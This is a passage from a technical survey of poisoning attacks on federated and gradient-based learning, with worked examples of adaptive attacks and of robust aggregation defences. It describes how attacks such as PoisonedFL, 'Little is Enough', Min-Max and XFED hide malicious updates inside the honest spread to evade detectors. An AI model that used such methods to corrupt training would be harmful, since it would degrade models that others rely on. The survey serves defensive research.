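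This is close to the learned policy of Zhang and colleagues, but with vectors instead of poisoned examples. Li and colleagues likewise prove an upper bound on how much the attacker loses through errors in its estimate of the data. They report that the policies significantly outperformed earlier attacks on real datasets and remained effective when the server used a robust aggregation rule. The attacker can train a policy against each rule in the simulator instead of designing a new attack by hand.

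Later work has extended the idea to other goals and methods. *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2023) trains a policy in a simulator to plant backdoors, and argues that existing defences look adequate mainly because researchers tested them against rule-of-thumb attacks. *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning-Based Poisoning Attack Framework Against Federated Learning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to adapt quickly to new situations.

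### Malicious updates that cancel out

Even without a simulator, an attacker can gain a lot by keeping its updates from working against each other. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that existing gradient attacks often push a parameter up in one round and down in the next. They measured this with the flipping rate, the proportion of entries in a malicious update that change sign between consecutive rounds.

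The measurements come from MNIST, with a server that used a trimmed mean and one fake client for every five genuine ones. The Fang attack tries to push the model as far off course as possible in each round. For roughly the first 1,000 rounds, its flipping rate was around 10% and the model's error was high. The rate then rose above 40%, and the model recovered even though the attack continued. MPAF, another attack, pushes the model towards a random one, and its flipping rate never fell below 35%.

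As a rough illustration, suppose each malicious update moves a parameter by one unit, and its sign flips at random between rounds. After 100 rounds, the parameter has typically moved 100 units from its starting value if the sign never flips, about 29 if it flips 10% of the time, and about 12 if it flips 40% of the time. If a defence has already shrunk each update, losing most of the remaining movement can make the attack fail.

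PoisonedFL, a gradient attack from Xie and colleagues, avoids this by choosing a random sign for every parameter at the start and keeping it throughout. The attacker doesn't need a target model, because moving a network far enough in almost any random direction ruins its accuracy. Only the size of the updates depends on the training so far. The attacker estimates the honest clients' updates from past models and uses them to set the relative size of each entry in its own update. It then tests statistically whether the model has been moving in the chosen direction. If not, it concludes that the server has been filtering out its updates and sends smaller ones.

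The attacker needs only the models the server sends out, and doesn't have to know which defence the server uses. Xie and colleagues report that PoisonedFL broke eight defences on five datasets, in many cases reducing the model to random guessing. In most cases it also caused more errors than earlier attacks, even when those attacks had access to every honest client's local model. A server could look for a constant set of signs, so they also tested a version that flips a small random part of the signs in each round. This version evaded a detector built for that pattern and lost little of its effect.

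## What adaptivity changes in convergence and in the final model

An attacker who supplies part of the data throughout training can bring about four different outcomes:

- The model converges to the one that clean data would have produced, though perhaps more slowly.
- The model settles some distance away, and further training doesn't close the gap.
- The model converges to a target that the attacker has chosen.
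- Training diverges, and the parameters grow without limit.

The same training run can be described as having a fixed error or as converging to a target. If an attacker moves an estimate from 0 to 0.4, the error is 0.4, and 0.4 is also the target if the attacker chose it. When the loss has a single minimum, the outcome depends mainly on the attacker's share and how strongly its data can influence the model, and observing the model helps the attacker little. Observing it can help much more when the loss has several minima.

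### The error floor

Suppose the clean loss is strongly convex with curvature m, meaning that it curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola ½mx² in every direction. It then has a single minimum, θ*, and the clean gradient pulls the model towards θ* with a strength of at least m times its distance from θ*. Suppose also that no poisoned gradient is longer than G.

Let D(t) be the distance from θ* at step t, and let the learner use the exact average gradient of the mixture. If the learning rate is below 1 divided by the largest curvature of the loss, the clean part of the update shrinks the distance by a factor of at least 1 − η(1−ε)m. The poisoned part adds at most ηεG. Together,

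D(t+1) ≤ (1 − η(1−ε)m) D(t) + ηεG

As the steps repeat, the starting distance stops mattering, and the final distance is at most

εG / ((1−ε)m)

This is the error floor, because more training can't guarantee a smaller error while poison arrives at a constant rate. The derivation uses only the length of the poisoned gradients, so it holds for both static and adaptive attackers. A static attacker can also reach the limit. If the clean loss is ½mθ² and every poisoned example has the gradient −G, the clean and poisoned contributions to the update cancel at exactly this distance.

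In the mean-estimation example, m is 1. When the estimate is 0.5, a poisoned value of 10 has a gradient of length 9.5, and the formula gives a shift of 0.05 × 9.5 / 0.95 = 0.5, the same as before. Lowering η from 0.1 to 0.01 only reduces the random fluctuation around the wrong value, from about 0.23 to 0.07.

### Why watching doesn't raise the average shift

In the version of the example with random turns, each point is poisoned with probability 0.05. Let z(t) be the value that the attacker submits at step t after seeing everything so far. Chance alone decides whether the learner receives it, so

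E[θ(t+1)] = (1−η) E[θ(t)] + ηε E[z(t)]

Since z(t) can't exceed 10, neither can its average, whatever rule the attacker follows. Sending 10 at every step makes the last term as large as possible. An adaptive attacker therefore can't achieve a higher average than the static one, either at any step or in the long run.

This argument works because the update is linear, so a poisoned value has the same effect on later estimates whatever the current estimate is. It also requires turns to be assigned at random. The argument applies only to the average. An attacker who sends 10 when the estimate is positive and −10 when it is negative produces a slightly larger mean squared error, so that error needs a separate bound.

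### When training recovers

The error floor assumes that the poison keeps coming at the same rate. Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021), in *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove a bound that depends on the total amount instead. They treat each gradient as an honest but noisy gradient plus an arbitrary perturbation caused by the poison. The loss must be convex but needs no minimum curvature, and the learner keeps its parameters within distance R of zero. After T steps with a suitable learning rate, the learner averages the models from all the steps. The expected loss of this average exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

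5R(A + B)/(2√T) + 2R × (average length of the perturbations)

Here A limits the typical length of the honest gradients, and B is the largest permitted perturbation. The perturbations may depend on the current model, so the bound covers adaptive attackers.

Suppose R, A and B all equal 1, and the attacker perturbs 5% of the steps by the full amount. The poison then contributes 0.1 to the bound however long training lasts. If the attacker perturbs 1,000 steps out of a million, the poison contributes 0.002, less than the 0.005 that remains from ordinary training. In general, the model converges to the right answer if the total perturbation grows more slowly than the number of steps. Wang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no optimisation method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

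They trained linear models on 500 to 60,000 poisoned MNIST images. Excess error fell as the number of images grew, and the curves' behavior seemed to change at a corruption level of about 250, close to the square root of 60,000. This roughly matches the theory, in which a total perturbation of order √T does no significant harm.

### Reaching a chosen model with fixed data

To hold the model at θ†, the poisoned data only have to cancel the clean gradient there. A static attacker who knows the clean distribution can therefore send, from the start, the same data an adaptive attacker would end up sending. If the clean loss is strongly convex and the poisoned examples have convex losses, the combined loss has a single minimum at θ†, and gradient descent with a small learning rate reaches it from any starting point. In such problems, an attacker who watches the model can't hold it anywhere that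 this static attacker couldn't.

The static attacker still has to find the right data. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, build the poisoned set one example at a time:

1. The attacker trains a model on the clean data and the poison chosen so far.
2. It finds the permitted example on which this model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the largest amount.
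3. It adds that example to the set and returns to step 1.

The attacker here reacts to its own copy of the model, and the real learner receives the whole poisoned set at once. Like Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker, it has the clean data and knows the training procedure, so it doesn't need to observe the learner.

Suya and colleagues prove that the trained model approaches any attainable target, meaning any model that training on some permitted data could produce. With convex losses and suitable regularisation, the largest difference in loss between the trained model and the target on any permitted example is at most of order (ln T)/T after T poisoned examples. But the number of clean examples stays fixed as T grows, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that an attacker who controls a small, fixed share of the training data can reach the target.

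They also derive a lower bound on the number of poisoned examples needed. Ignoring regularisation, suppose the target model's total loss on the clean data is 1,000 higher than a rival model's, and each poisoned example can reduce this gap by at most 2. The attacker then needs at least 500 poisoned examples, because with fewer the learner would still choose the rival.

In one experiment, the attacker wanted a linear classifier trained on 15,682 census records to label a cluster of low-income people as high-income. Adding 1,866 poisoned records, about 11% of the combined dataset, reduced accuracy on that cluster from 100% to 0.5%. Any attack would have needed at least 1,667 poisoned records to produce the same model, so this one was close to optimal. It was less efficient on handwritten 1s and 7s, where it used 1,737 poisoned images to reduce overall accuracy from 98.9% to 94.6%, and the lower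 bound for producing the same model was 874. The learner had no defence in either case, and the attacker could choose any features and labels within the input space.

### Divergence

The error floor disappears if poisoned gradients can grow with the parameters. An example devised for this report uses a least-squares model that predicts θx from the input x. Every clean example has input 1 and correct answer 0, so the clean gradient is θ. The attacker controls 5% of each large batch and sends examples with input 30 and answer 0. These answers are also correct, because the best model, θ = 0, predicts them exactly.

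A poisoned example has the gradient 900θ, which makes the average gradient about 46θ. With η = 0.1, every step multiplies θ by about −3.6, so θ diverges from any starting value other than 0, even if the attacker never observes the model. The learner can prevent the divergence by rescaling its inputs or clipping its gradients.

However, limiting gradient length isn't always enough. If the clean loss flattens out far from its minimum, the clean gradient there may be shorter than εG/(1−ε). An attacker who gets the model that far can push it outwards indefinitely.

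### A loss with two minima

This report earlier used the loss ¼(θ² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and +1, to show an obstacle to steering. An attacker with a 5% share and gradients of norm at most G = 5 couldn't push the model up from −1 past the point where the clean gradient reaches its peak value of about 0.385. The calculation that follows is this report's own, not a published result.

To get past that point, the attacker needs εG to exceed (1−ε) × 0.385, which requires a share of more than 0.385/5.385, or about 7.1%. The table shows where a model that starts at −1 ends up when the attacker pushes upwards at full strength.

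| Poisoned share | Position while the poison continues | Position after it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.83 | −1 |
| 7% | −0.65 | −1 |
| 8% | 1.17 | +1 |
| 10% | 1.21 | +1 |

With a share of 8% and η = 0.1, the model passes 0 after about 95 steps. The clean data then pull it towards +1, so the model won't return even if the attacker stops. In the mean-estimation example, by contrast, a shift of 0.5 falls below 0.003 within 50 clean steps.

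Because the effect can be permanent, the timing of the poison matters. Suppose training lasts 1,000 steps and the attacker can supply 1% of all the data. If it spreads the poison evenly, the model moves only from −1 to about −0.97. If it instead supplies 10% of each batch for a short period, the model passes 0 after about 42 steps, when the attacker has used less than half its budget.

A static attacker could plan this burst in advance if it controlled the order of the data. But if the learner shuffles the dataset before training, this spreads the poison evenly. An attacker who sends data during training can still control when the poison arrives.

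Watching the model also helps an attacker who doesn't know where the model will start. Suppose the model starts at −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the attacker wants to move it to the other minimum. An adaptive attacker with a share of 8% sees where the model is and pushes it in the right direction. A static attacker has to choose its sequence of pushes without knowing the start. With a small learning rate, a model that starts at −1 stays below one that starts at +1 if both receive the same pushes, so no fixed sequence can move each to the other's minimum. The static attacker therefore succeeds at most half the time.

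The 7.1% threshold applies only to this loss and this value of G. In a network with many parameters, there may be an easier way around the barrier. The 8% attacker's pushes are also small, at most 0.04 per step, so a defence with no memory of earlier rounds might let them all through.

Wang and colleagues' results for neural networks with one hidden layer cover only limited attacks. They assume that a margin separates the two classes in a suitable feature space. SGD then still learns a good classifier from n examples if the total change to the inputs is at most of order √n, if the attacker changes every input by a sufficiently small amount, or if the attacker flips at most roughly a 1/√n share of the labels.

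These guarantees require a network that is neither too narrow nor too wide. In experiments with widths from 10 to 100,000, accuracy on clean test data rose with width when the training data were clean. With poisoned data, it rose at first, levelled off and then fell. Wang and colleagues haven't proved that excessive width causes the fall. Their attacker alters the dataset before training and doesn't know the learner's random choices, so the experiments don't measure how much watching the model would help an attacker.

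### Why the equivalence of statistical adversaries doesn't settle the question

Blanc and Valiant proved that sample-aware and oblivious attackers are almost equally powerful. Their proof shows why this result does not rule out a large advantage from watching the model.

One direction is fairly easy. A sample-aware attacker can imitate an oblivious one by changing each point with the probabilities the oblivious attacker would have used. The changes may occasionally exceed the attacker's budget, but a small correction fixes that.

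For the other direction, Blanc and Valiant must show that an oblivious attacker could have produced nearly the same random subsample. A single corrupted distribution isn't always enough to do this. Suppose the clean data are fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and the attacker may change half of them. A sample-aware attacker can change every flip to match the more common result. Two points drawn from the corrupted sample are then either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. Independent draws from one distribution can't produce this pattern.

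An oblivious attacker can still copy the attack by tossing its own coin and using the result to make every point 0 or every point 1. Blanc and Valiant prove that a randomised imitation of this kind always exists, up to a small error δ. Randomising doesn't make the oblivious attacker any stronger, because at least one of the distributions it chooses from must do as well as the average.

To construct the imitation, they reveal k random points of the corrupted sample and look at the distribution of the rest, given those points. By the pinning lemma, revealing enough points makes small groups of the others nearly independent, as draws from an oblivious attacker's distribution must be. But if they reveal too many, the distribution of the rest may exceed the attacker's budget. If n is the size of the subsample and d is the number of options for each point, near-independence requires k to be of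 order n² ln d/δ². Staying within the budget then requires a full sample of order n²k ln d/δ². Substituting for k gives the n⁴(ln d)²/δ⁴ in their theorem.

The formula gives no finite sample size if d is infinite. Blanc and Valiant cite a later result in which the equivalence fails for this reason. In that result, a learner can complete a certain task with a finite sample when an oblivious attacker adds points, but not when a sample-aware attacker does.

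Their results also cover a sequential attacker. In the malicious noise model, points arrive one at a time, and each comes from the attacker with a fixed probability. The attacker sees all the earlier points but not the later ones. Bose and colleagues study a very similar attacker, but subsampling can't protect their learner because the learner updates on each point as it arrives instead of collecting a larger sample first.

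Blanc and colleagues had already described reacting to an algorithm's past behaviour as a "notably different notion of adaptivity". They proved that seeing the sample before corrupting it gives an attacker little advantage against algorithms that use data only through estimated averages. The result covers gradient descent on a fixed dataset, since each step needs only an average gradient. In that setting, all the averages come from the same corrupted dataset, whereas an attacker who reacts during training can supply different data at each step. This is how the adaptive attacker in the two-minimum example can push up from one start and down from the other.

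For one basic problem, sample-aware and oblivious attackers are even closer. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study a learner that must decide which of two known distributions produced its data. Up to a constant factor, the sample size it needs against a sample-aware attacker with share ε lies between the sizes it needs against oblivious attackers with slightly smaller and larger shares, such as 0.99ε and 1.01ε. However, Vallinayagam and colleagues also found pairs of distributions for which a tiny increase in ε makes the required sample vastly larger, so these two bounds can be far apart.

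### Limits for continual learning

In continual learning, a model learns from a sequence of datasets, called tasks, and usually can't return to earlier ones. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) studies learners that are penalized for moving away from the previous model as they fit each new task. The attacker knows the current model and dataset, so it can adapt.

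Attacks can be classified in three ways. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks, K, grows in proportion to the total number, T, and infrequent if K stays fixed. It is unbounded if the permitted mean squared perturbation, M, grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if M grows more slowly. It is shifted if the perturbation has a non-zero average given everything the attacker knows, and non-shifted if that average is zero.

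| Frequency | Size | Pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded or unbounded | Shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Non-shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Convergence, with squared error of order K²/T |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Convergence, with the attack adding a squared error of order M/T in a special case |

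A static attacker is enough to prove both negative results. For shifted attacks, Hu and Duan use a model with one parameter, whose correct value is w*. Its update is

w(t) − w* = c(t)(w(t−1) − w*) + (1 − c(t))(noise + Δ)

where c(t), between 0 and 1, depends on the penalty, and Δ is the shift that the attacker adds to every task. If the learner eventually forgets its starting error, the average error approaches Δ. If it doesn't, the starting error remains even without an attack. This is the mean-estimation update with a changing learning rate, 1 − c(t).

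In this proof, the attacker poisons every task, so the learner never sees clean data and cannot tell that Δ isn't part of the correct answer. If the attacker shifts only a random share ε of the tasks and the learner sets its penalties in advance, the same calculation gives a lasting average error of εΔ. A learner that detects and rejects shifted tasks might do better.

The other negative result follows from how noise averages out. If each task carries independent noise with variance M, averaging over T tasks can't reduce the variance below about M/T. When M grows in proportion to T, this bound never approaches zero, even though the noise doesn't push the model in any particular direction.

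For infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan compare successive updates and discard the two latest models when the comparison looks abnormal. Their guarantee covers linear regression when every task has the same correct parameters and the attacker can change only the labels. With ten poisoned tasks, increasing the total number of tasks from 100 to 10,000 makes the bound on the squared error 100 times smaller. One experiment divided CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, into 100 tasks and poisoned ten. The method detected every attack, and accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack. The learner trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, which makes the problem close to the linear case.

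In the frequent, bounded, non-shifted case, the attacker can use what it sees of the model and data to concentrate noise where the learner is most sensitive. This slows convergence, but the noise must average to zero given everything the attacker knows, so the attacker can't use that knowledge to push the model consistently in one direction.

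## Combining client updates robustly within one round

In federated learning, the server sees only what the clients send back, so it can first limit an attack when it combines their updates. To do this, it replaces the plain average with a robust aggregation rule. The rules in this section mostly use the updates of a single round, without trusted data or records of earlier rounds.

### One update can move a plain average anywhere

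Suppose ten clients have equal weight, and one of them is malicious and wants the average to be U. If the other nine updates add up to S, the malicious client sends 10U − S. With S = 9 and U = −5, that is −59. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that this attack works against any rule that multiplies each update by a fixed non-zero weight and adds up the results, so choosing different weights doesn't help. The client doesn't need to know S exactly. If its guess is off by 2, the average misses U by only 0.2.

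Picking one update instead of averaging isn't automatically safer. Blanchard and colleagues show that choosing the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others tolerates one malicious client but not two. Suppose eight honest updates add up to 8 and one malicious client sends −100. A second malicious client then sends the average of these nine numbers, about −10.2. This leaves the average unchanged, and the average is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to the updates, so the server picks −10.2.

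### Four robust rules and ten updates

The following example was worked out for this report. Eight honest clients send these values for a single parameter:

0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5

Their average is 1.0, which is what the server would like to recover. Two more clients are malicious, so n = 10 and f = 2, where n is the number of clients and f the number of malicious ones. The server knows f, or at least an upper limit on it, but not which clients are malicious. It could use any of four rules:

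- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately, or the average of the two middle values if n is even.
- The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the largest and smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Here it drops two from each end.
- Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 closest others, which is six here. It returns the update with the lowest total.
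- Multi-Krum calculates the same scores but averages several of the best updates, as *PIRATE* (2019), a paper on distributed learning in 5G networks, describes it. Here it averages four.

The table shows the results for two attacks. In the first, both malicious clients send −10. In the second, both send 0.5.

| Rule | Both send −10 | Both send 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −1.20 | 0.90 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.90 |
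| Trimmed mean | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Krum | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.03 | 0.90 |

The first attack reverses the sign of the plain mean, but all four robust rules stay close to 1.0. Krum gives −10 a score of more than 580, because each malicious update has only one other update nearby. The update 1.1 has the lowest score, 0.47.

The second attack is harder to counter because 0.5 lies within the range of the honest values. Krum now returns 0.7, an honest but unrepresentative update. The two malicious values near it lower its score from 0.96 to 0.43, just below the score for 1.1. None of the robust rules beats the plain mean against this attack.

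Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of malicious ones. It also requires the honest updates to be close together compared with the length of the true gradient. For ten clients, two of them malicious, Blanchard and colleagues' theorem requires the standard deviation of an honest update to be less than a sixth of that length. In the example, it is about a third, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

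*Fall of Empires* (2019) points out that this condition gets harder to meet as training goes on, because the gradient shrinks near a minimum while the differences between clients need not. The median has a similar weakness. In an example from the same paper, three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two malicious ones send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1 but the honest average is +0.1, so the learner moves in the wrong direction.

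If all the honest data come from one distribution, more data can reduce the damage. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, prove that gradient descent with a trimmed mean then finds parameters with an error of order

ε/√s + 1/√(sn)

for strongly convex losses, where s is the number of examples per client. They also prove that no method can do better, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. With 100 clients, 10,000 examples each and a malicious share of 10%, both terms are 0.001. The attack then adds about as much to the bound as the limited amount of data does, and both parts shrink as the clients collect more. The median has an additional error of order 1/s.

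### Measuring a rule against the honest spread

When clients' data differ, their honest updates stay apart however much data each client has. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, therefore judge a rule by comparing its error with the spread of the honest updates. If F is the rule's output and x̄ is the average of the honest updates xᵢ, the rule must satisfy

‖F − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the honest clients)

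for some constant κ. The inequality has to hold for any n updates, and whichever n − f of them are honest. A smaller κ means a more accurate rule. The plain mean has no finite κ, since one client can make the left side as large as it likes.

In the worked example, the average squared distance on the right is 0.11. Krum's squared error in the second attack is 0.3² = 0.09, so Krum's κ must be at least 0.82.

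Allouah and colleagues derive κ for several rules. The table leaves out constant factors and uses r for f/(n − 2f).

| Rule | κ | 2 malicious out of 10 | 1 malicious out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | r(1 + r) | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Krum | 1 + r | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Median | (1 + r)² | 1.78 | 1.02 |
| Lowest possible for any rule | r | 0.33 | 0.01 |

For Krum and the median, κ stays near 1 even when almost every client is honest. Krum returns one client's update, which may be far from the average of the other honest updates. The median can also be far from the mean if the honest values are skewed. The geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the updates, has the same formula for κ as the ordinary median.

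### The heterogeneity floor

The constant κ determines how good the final model can be. Let ζ² be an upper limit on the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean. Allouah and colleagues prove that after T steps with a suitable learning rate, the server can find a model at which the average honest gradient has a squared length of at most

4κζ² + 4LΔ/T

Here L is the largest rate at which the gradient can change, and Δ is the difference between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so a smaller gradient means training is closer to finishing. The second term shrinks with more training, but the first doesn't.

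If all the honest clients have the same gradients, ζ is zero and the first term disappears. Otherwise, no rule can remove the error floor. For any method that works on every set of clients with this much heterogeneity, the squared gradient can remain as large as a constant times (f/n)ζ², because the server can't tell attackers from honest clients with unusual data.

When the share of malicious clients is clearly below half, the trimmed mean's error is of the same order as this lower limit. Krum and the median have larger errors than the trimmed mean when few clients are malicious, because their κ doesn't shrink as f/n shrinks.

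### Mixing updates before combining them

Allouah and colleagues improve these rules by adding a step called nearest-neighbour mixing. The server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself, then applies the robust rule to these averages. The mixed honest updates lie much closer together than the originals, so a rule whose error depends on their spread becomes more accurate.

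In the first attack on the ten clients, the eight nearest neighbours of every honest update are the eight honest updates. Mixing therefore changes each honest update to exactly 1.0 and each −10 to −1.85. The median, trimmed mean and Krum then all return 1.0. Mixing separates the malicious values less cleanly in the second attack, because several honest updates have both 0.5s among their nearest neighbours.

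Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes a rule's constant from κ to at most

8f(κ + 1)/(n − f)

If κ = 1 and one client in 100 is malicious, the new limit is about 0.16. With two malicious clients out of ten, it is 4, which is worse than the limit of 1 before mixing. The formula can't guarantee an improvement for any rule unless fewer than one client in nine is malicious. For larger shares, the case for mixing depends on experiments.

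An earlier method called bucketing does something similar with random groups. The server averages the updates in each small group and gives these averages to the robust rule. Averaging in pairs halves the variance of independent updates. However, if two of ten clients are malicious and land in different pairs, they corrupt two of the five averages, which raises the malicious share of the inputs from 20% to 40%.

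Allouah and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST under five attacks. Four of the 17 clients were malicious, and the data differed greatly between clients. The table gives the accuracy of each combination of methods under the attack that reduced it most. With no malicious clients, accuracy was 98%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
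| Median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |

These figures are the highest accuracy at any point in training, so the final models may have been worse. Mixing didn't help in every case, and under the "Little is Enough" attack it lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92% to 81%. Its main advantage was that it reduced the worst-case damage across attacks, which matters because an operator usually can't know which attack to expect. Mixing requires comparing every pair of clients, as Krum does, so the computation grows with the square of the number of clients.

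### Attacks that hide in the honest spread

A robust rule has to tolerate differences between honest clients, and a defence-aware attacker can exploit that tolerance. The attacker estimates the average honest update, chooses a harmful direction and moves as far in that direction as it can without standing out. Baruch and colleagues' "Little is Enough" attack (2019) measures this distance in standard deviations of the honest updates. The second attack in the worked example is of this kind, since 0.5 is about one and a half standard deviations below the honest average.

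Such an attack can be even harder to detect when there are many parameters. Suppose each honest update varies independently around the average in each of d parameters, with standard deviation σ. Two honest updates are typically σ√(2d) apart, or about 1.41σ√d. If the malicious clients all submit the honest average shifted by half a standard deviation in every parameter, their update is about 1.12σ√d from each honest one. It is therefore more typical than an honest update by Krum's measure. When the server averages the updates, the honest clients' deviations mostly cancel, but the malicious shifts add up because they are all in the same direction.

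Fang and colleagues (2020) instead designed attacks around particular rules, so their attacker has to know which rule the server uses. Shejwalkar and Humansadr (2021) developed attacks for attackers who know the rule and for those who don't. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two that don't require knowing the rule. In the Min-Max attack, the attacker shifts its update as far as it can without being farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The Min-Sum attack instead limits the update's total distance to the honest updates. With the ten clients, both limits would allow the attacker to send 0.4, the lowest value that any honest client sends.

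Heterogeneity helps all these attackers, because larger differences between honest clients can conceal larger shifts. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason similarity-based rules work much less well when clients have different kinds of data.

#### Attackers who don't communicate

In most of these attacks, the malicious clients share information and send the same or nearly the same update. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) argue in *XFED* that such coordination is unrealistic for phones. Earlier work suggested that an attacker needs about 20% of the clients, so attacking a system with a million devices would mean coordinating 200,000 of them. Traffic between those devices could reveal the attack, and losing the server that controls them could end it.

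XFED is a gradient attack in which the compromised clients never communicate with each other or with a central controller. Each client works alone:

1. It computes an honest update from its own data.
2. It adds a harmful vector of a kind fixed in advance.
3. It sets the length of that vector using only the models it has received from the server so far.

The attacker is adaptive but doesn't need to know the server's rule for combining updates. Mouri and colleagues report that the XFED attack got past eight defences on six datasets and did more damage than six earlier attacks.

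The clients still share a plan. Mouri and colleagues suggest that malware could give every infected device the same objective before training, and their definition of a non-communicating attack allows this. XFED therefore shows that an attacker does not need contact during training, but the attacker must still infect enough devices first.

#### Bending updates instead of discarding them

Xiao and colleagues respond to heterogeneity by correcting unusual updates instead of removing them. Their method, DRAG, compares each client's update g with a reference direction v, a running average of earlier combined updates. It measures their disagreement as

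λ = c(1 − cos φ)

where φ is the angle between g and v, and c is a setting between 0 and 1. It then replaces the update with

(1 − λ)g + λ(‖g‖/‖v‖)v

When g and v point the same way, λ is zero and the update doesn't change. When they point in opposite directions and c = 0.5, λ is 1 and the formula replaces the update with a vector of the same length in the direction of v.

DRAG by itself aligns only honest clients' updates, because each client applies the formula to its own update and a malicious one could skip it. For systems under attack, Xiao and colleagues propose a second version, BR-DRAG, in which the server gets the reference direction from a small set of vetted data. They prove its convergence under weaker assumptions about the share of malicious clients, but the guarantee depends on how well the vetted data represent the honest clients.

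### When the plain mean beats robust rules

The case against the plain mean assumes that a malicious client can send anything. In a label poisoning attack, malicious clients change only the labels of their training examples and otherwise train as usual. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the plain mean can then do better than robust rules if the clients' data differ enough from one another.

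In an example devised for this report, nine honest clients each hold pictures of a different digit. For one parameter, the client with the 7s sends an update of 9 and the other eight send 0, so the honest average is 1. A tenth client has poisoned labels and sends x.

The median is 0 whatever x is, and so is Krum's result. Both rules ignore the only client with information about this parameter, so their error is 1 even if the tenth client does no harm. The plain mean is (9 + x)/10, and its error is |x − 1|/10. If poisoned labels can only produce values of x between −9 and 9, the mean's error is at most 1, so it does at least as well as the median and Krum for every possible x, and usually much better. But a gradient attacker could send x = −1,000 and move the mean to −99.1.

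#### Why false labels have limited influence

Peng and colleagues prove that such a limit exists for softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes. The model has a separate block of parameters for each class. If an example has input x and the model gives class k a probability of pₖ, the gradient for that class's block is (pₖ − 1)x if k is the label and pₖx if it isn't. Changing the label therefore changes the gradient by −x in one block and +x in another, which moves it a distance of √2 times the length of x. The attacker can't increase this distance by choosing a different false label or by waiting for a different model.

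Let A be the greatest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the average honest gradient, and let h be the greatest distance between an honest client's gradient and that average. Peng and colleagues prove that the squared gradient settles at no more than order ε²A² with the plain mean, and no more than order ρ²h² with a robust rule. Here ρ is similar to κ and measures the rule's error relative to h. It can't be lower than ε/(1 − 2ε) when ε is below a third.

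The comparison therefore depends on A and h. If the clients have similar data, h is small and the robust rules have the better guarantee. If each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has, h is of the same order as A. The table gives the limits for that case, in units of h² and without constant factors. Centred clipping shortens updates that lie too far from a reference point, and FABA repeatedly discards the update farthest from the average of those that remain.

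| Rule | Error limit | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | ε² | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | ε²/(1 − 2ε)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| FABA | ε²/(1 − 3ε)² | 0.02 | 9 |
| Centred clipping | ε | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Peng and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee an error below order ε²h² in this case unless it knows which clients are poisoned. The plain mean is therefore optimal up to a constant factor. The figures for the other rules are upper limits, so they don't prove that those rules do worse. At small shares, the trimmed mean and FABA have errors of the same order as the plain mean's.

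These results are compatible with the earlier finding by Farhadkhani and colleagues that robust rules are optimal against data poisoning, because their theory allows poisoned data to have an unlimited effect on the gradient, whereas Peng and colleagues assume a limit.

#### What the experiments found

Peng and colleagues tested ten clients, one of them poisoned. They divided the data among the clients in three ways: evenly at random, with moderate differences between clients, and with a single class per client. A static attacker changed each label b to 9 − b, while an adaptive attacker changed each label to the class that the current model gave the lowest probability.

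The plain mean performed best under both attacks when each client had data from only one class. This held for softmax regression and a small neural network on MNIST, and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. All the methods still lost accuracy compared with training without an attack, and the trimmed mean failed altogether on the neural networks.

When the data were evenly divided, the plain mean was clearly the worst rule for softmax regression, while the robust rules stayed close to the accuracy reached without an attack. When the clients' data differed moderately, the best rules for softmax regression were FABA and LFighter, a defence that groups similar gradients and discards the smaller, denser groups. The choice of rule mattered less for the neural networks in these two settings, and the plain mean often did about as well as the best alternatives.

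In another test, Peng and colleagues varied how much the clients differed and the probability that the poisoned client changed a label. In the most heterogeneous setting, the plain mean was best at every probability, including zero. The robust rules lost accuracy even without an attack because they treated unusual honest clients as possible attackers. In the next most heterogeneous setting, the plain mean was best unless the attacker changed every label, in which case a robust rule did better.

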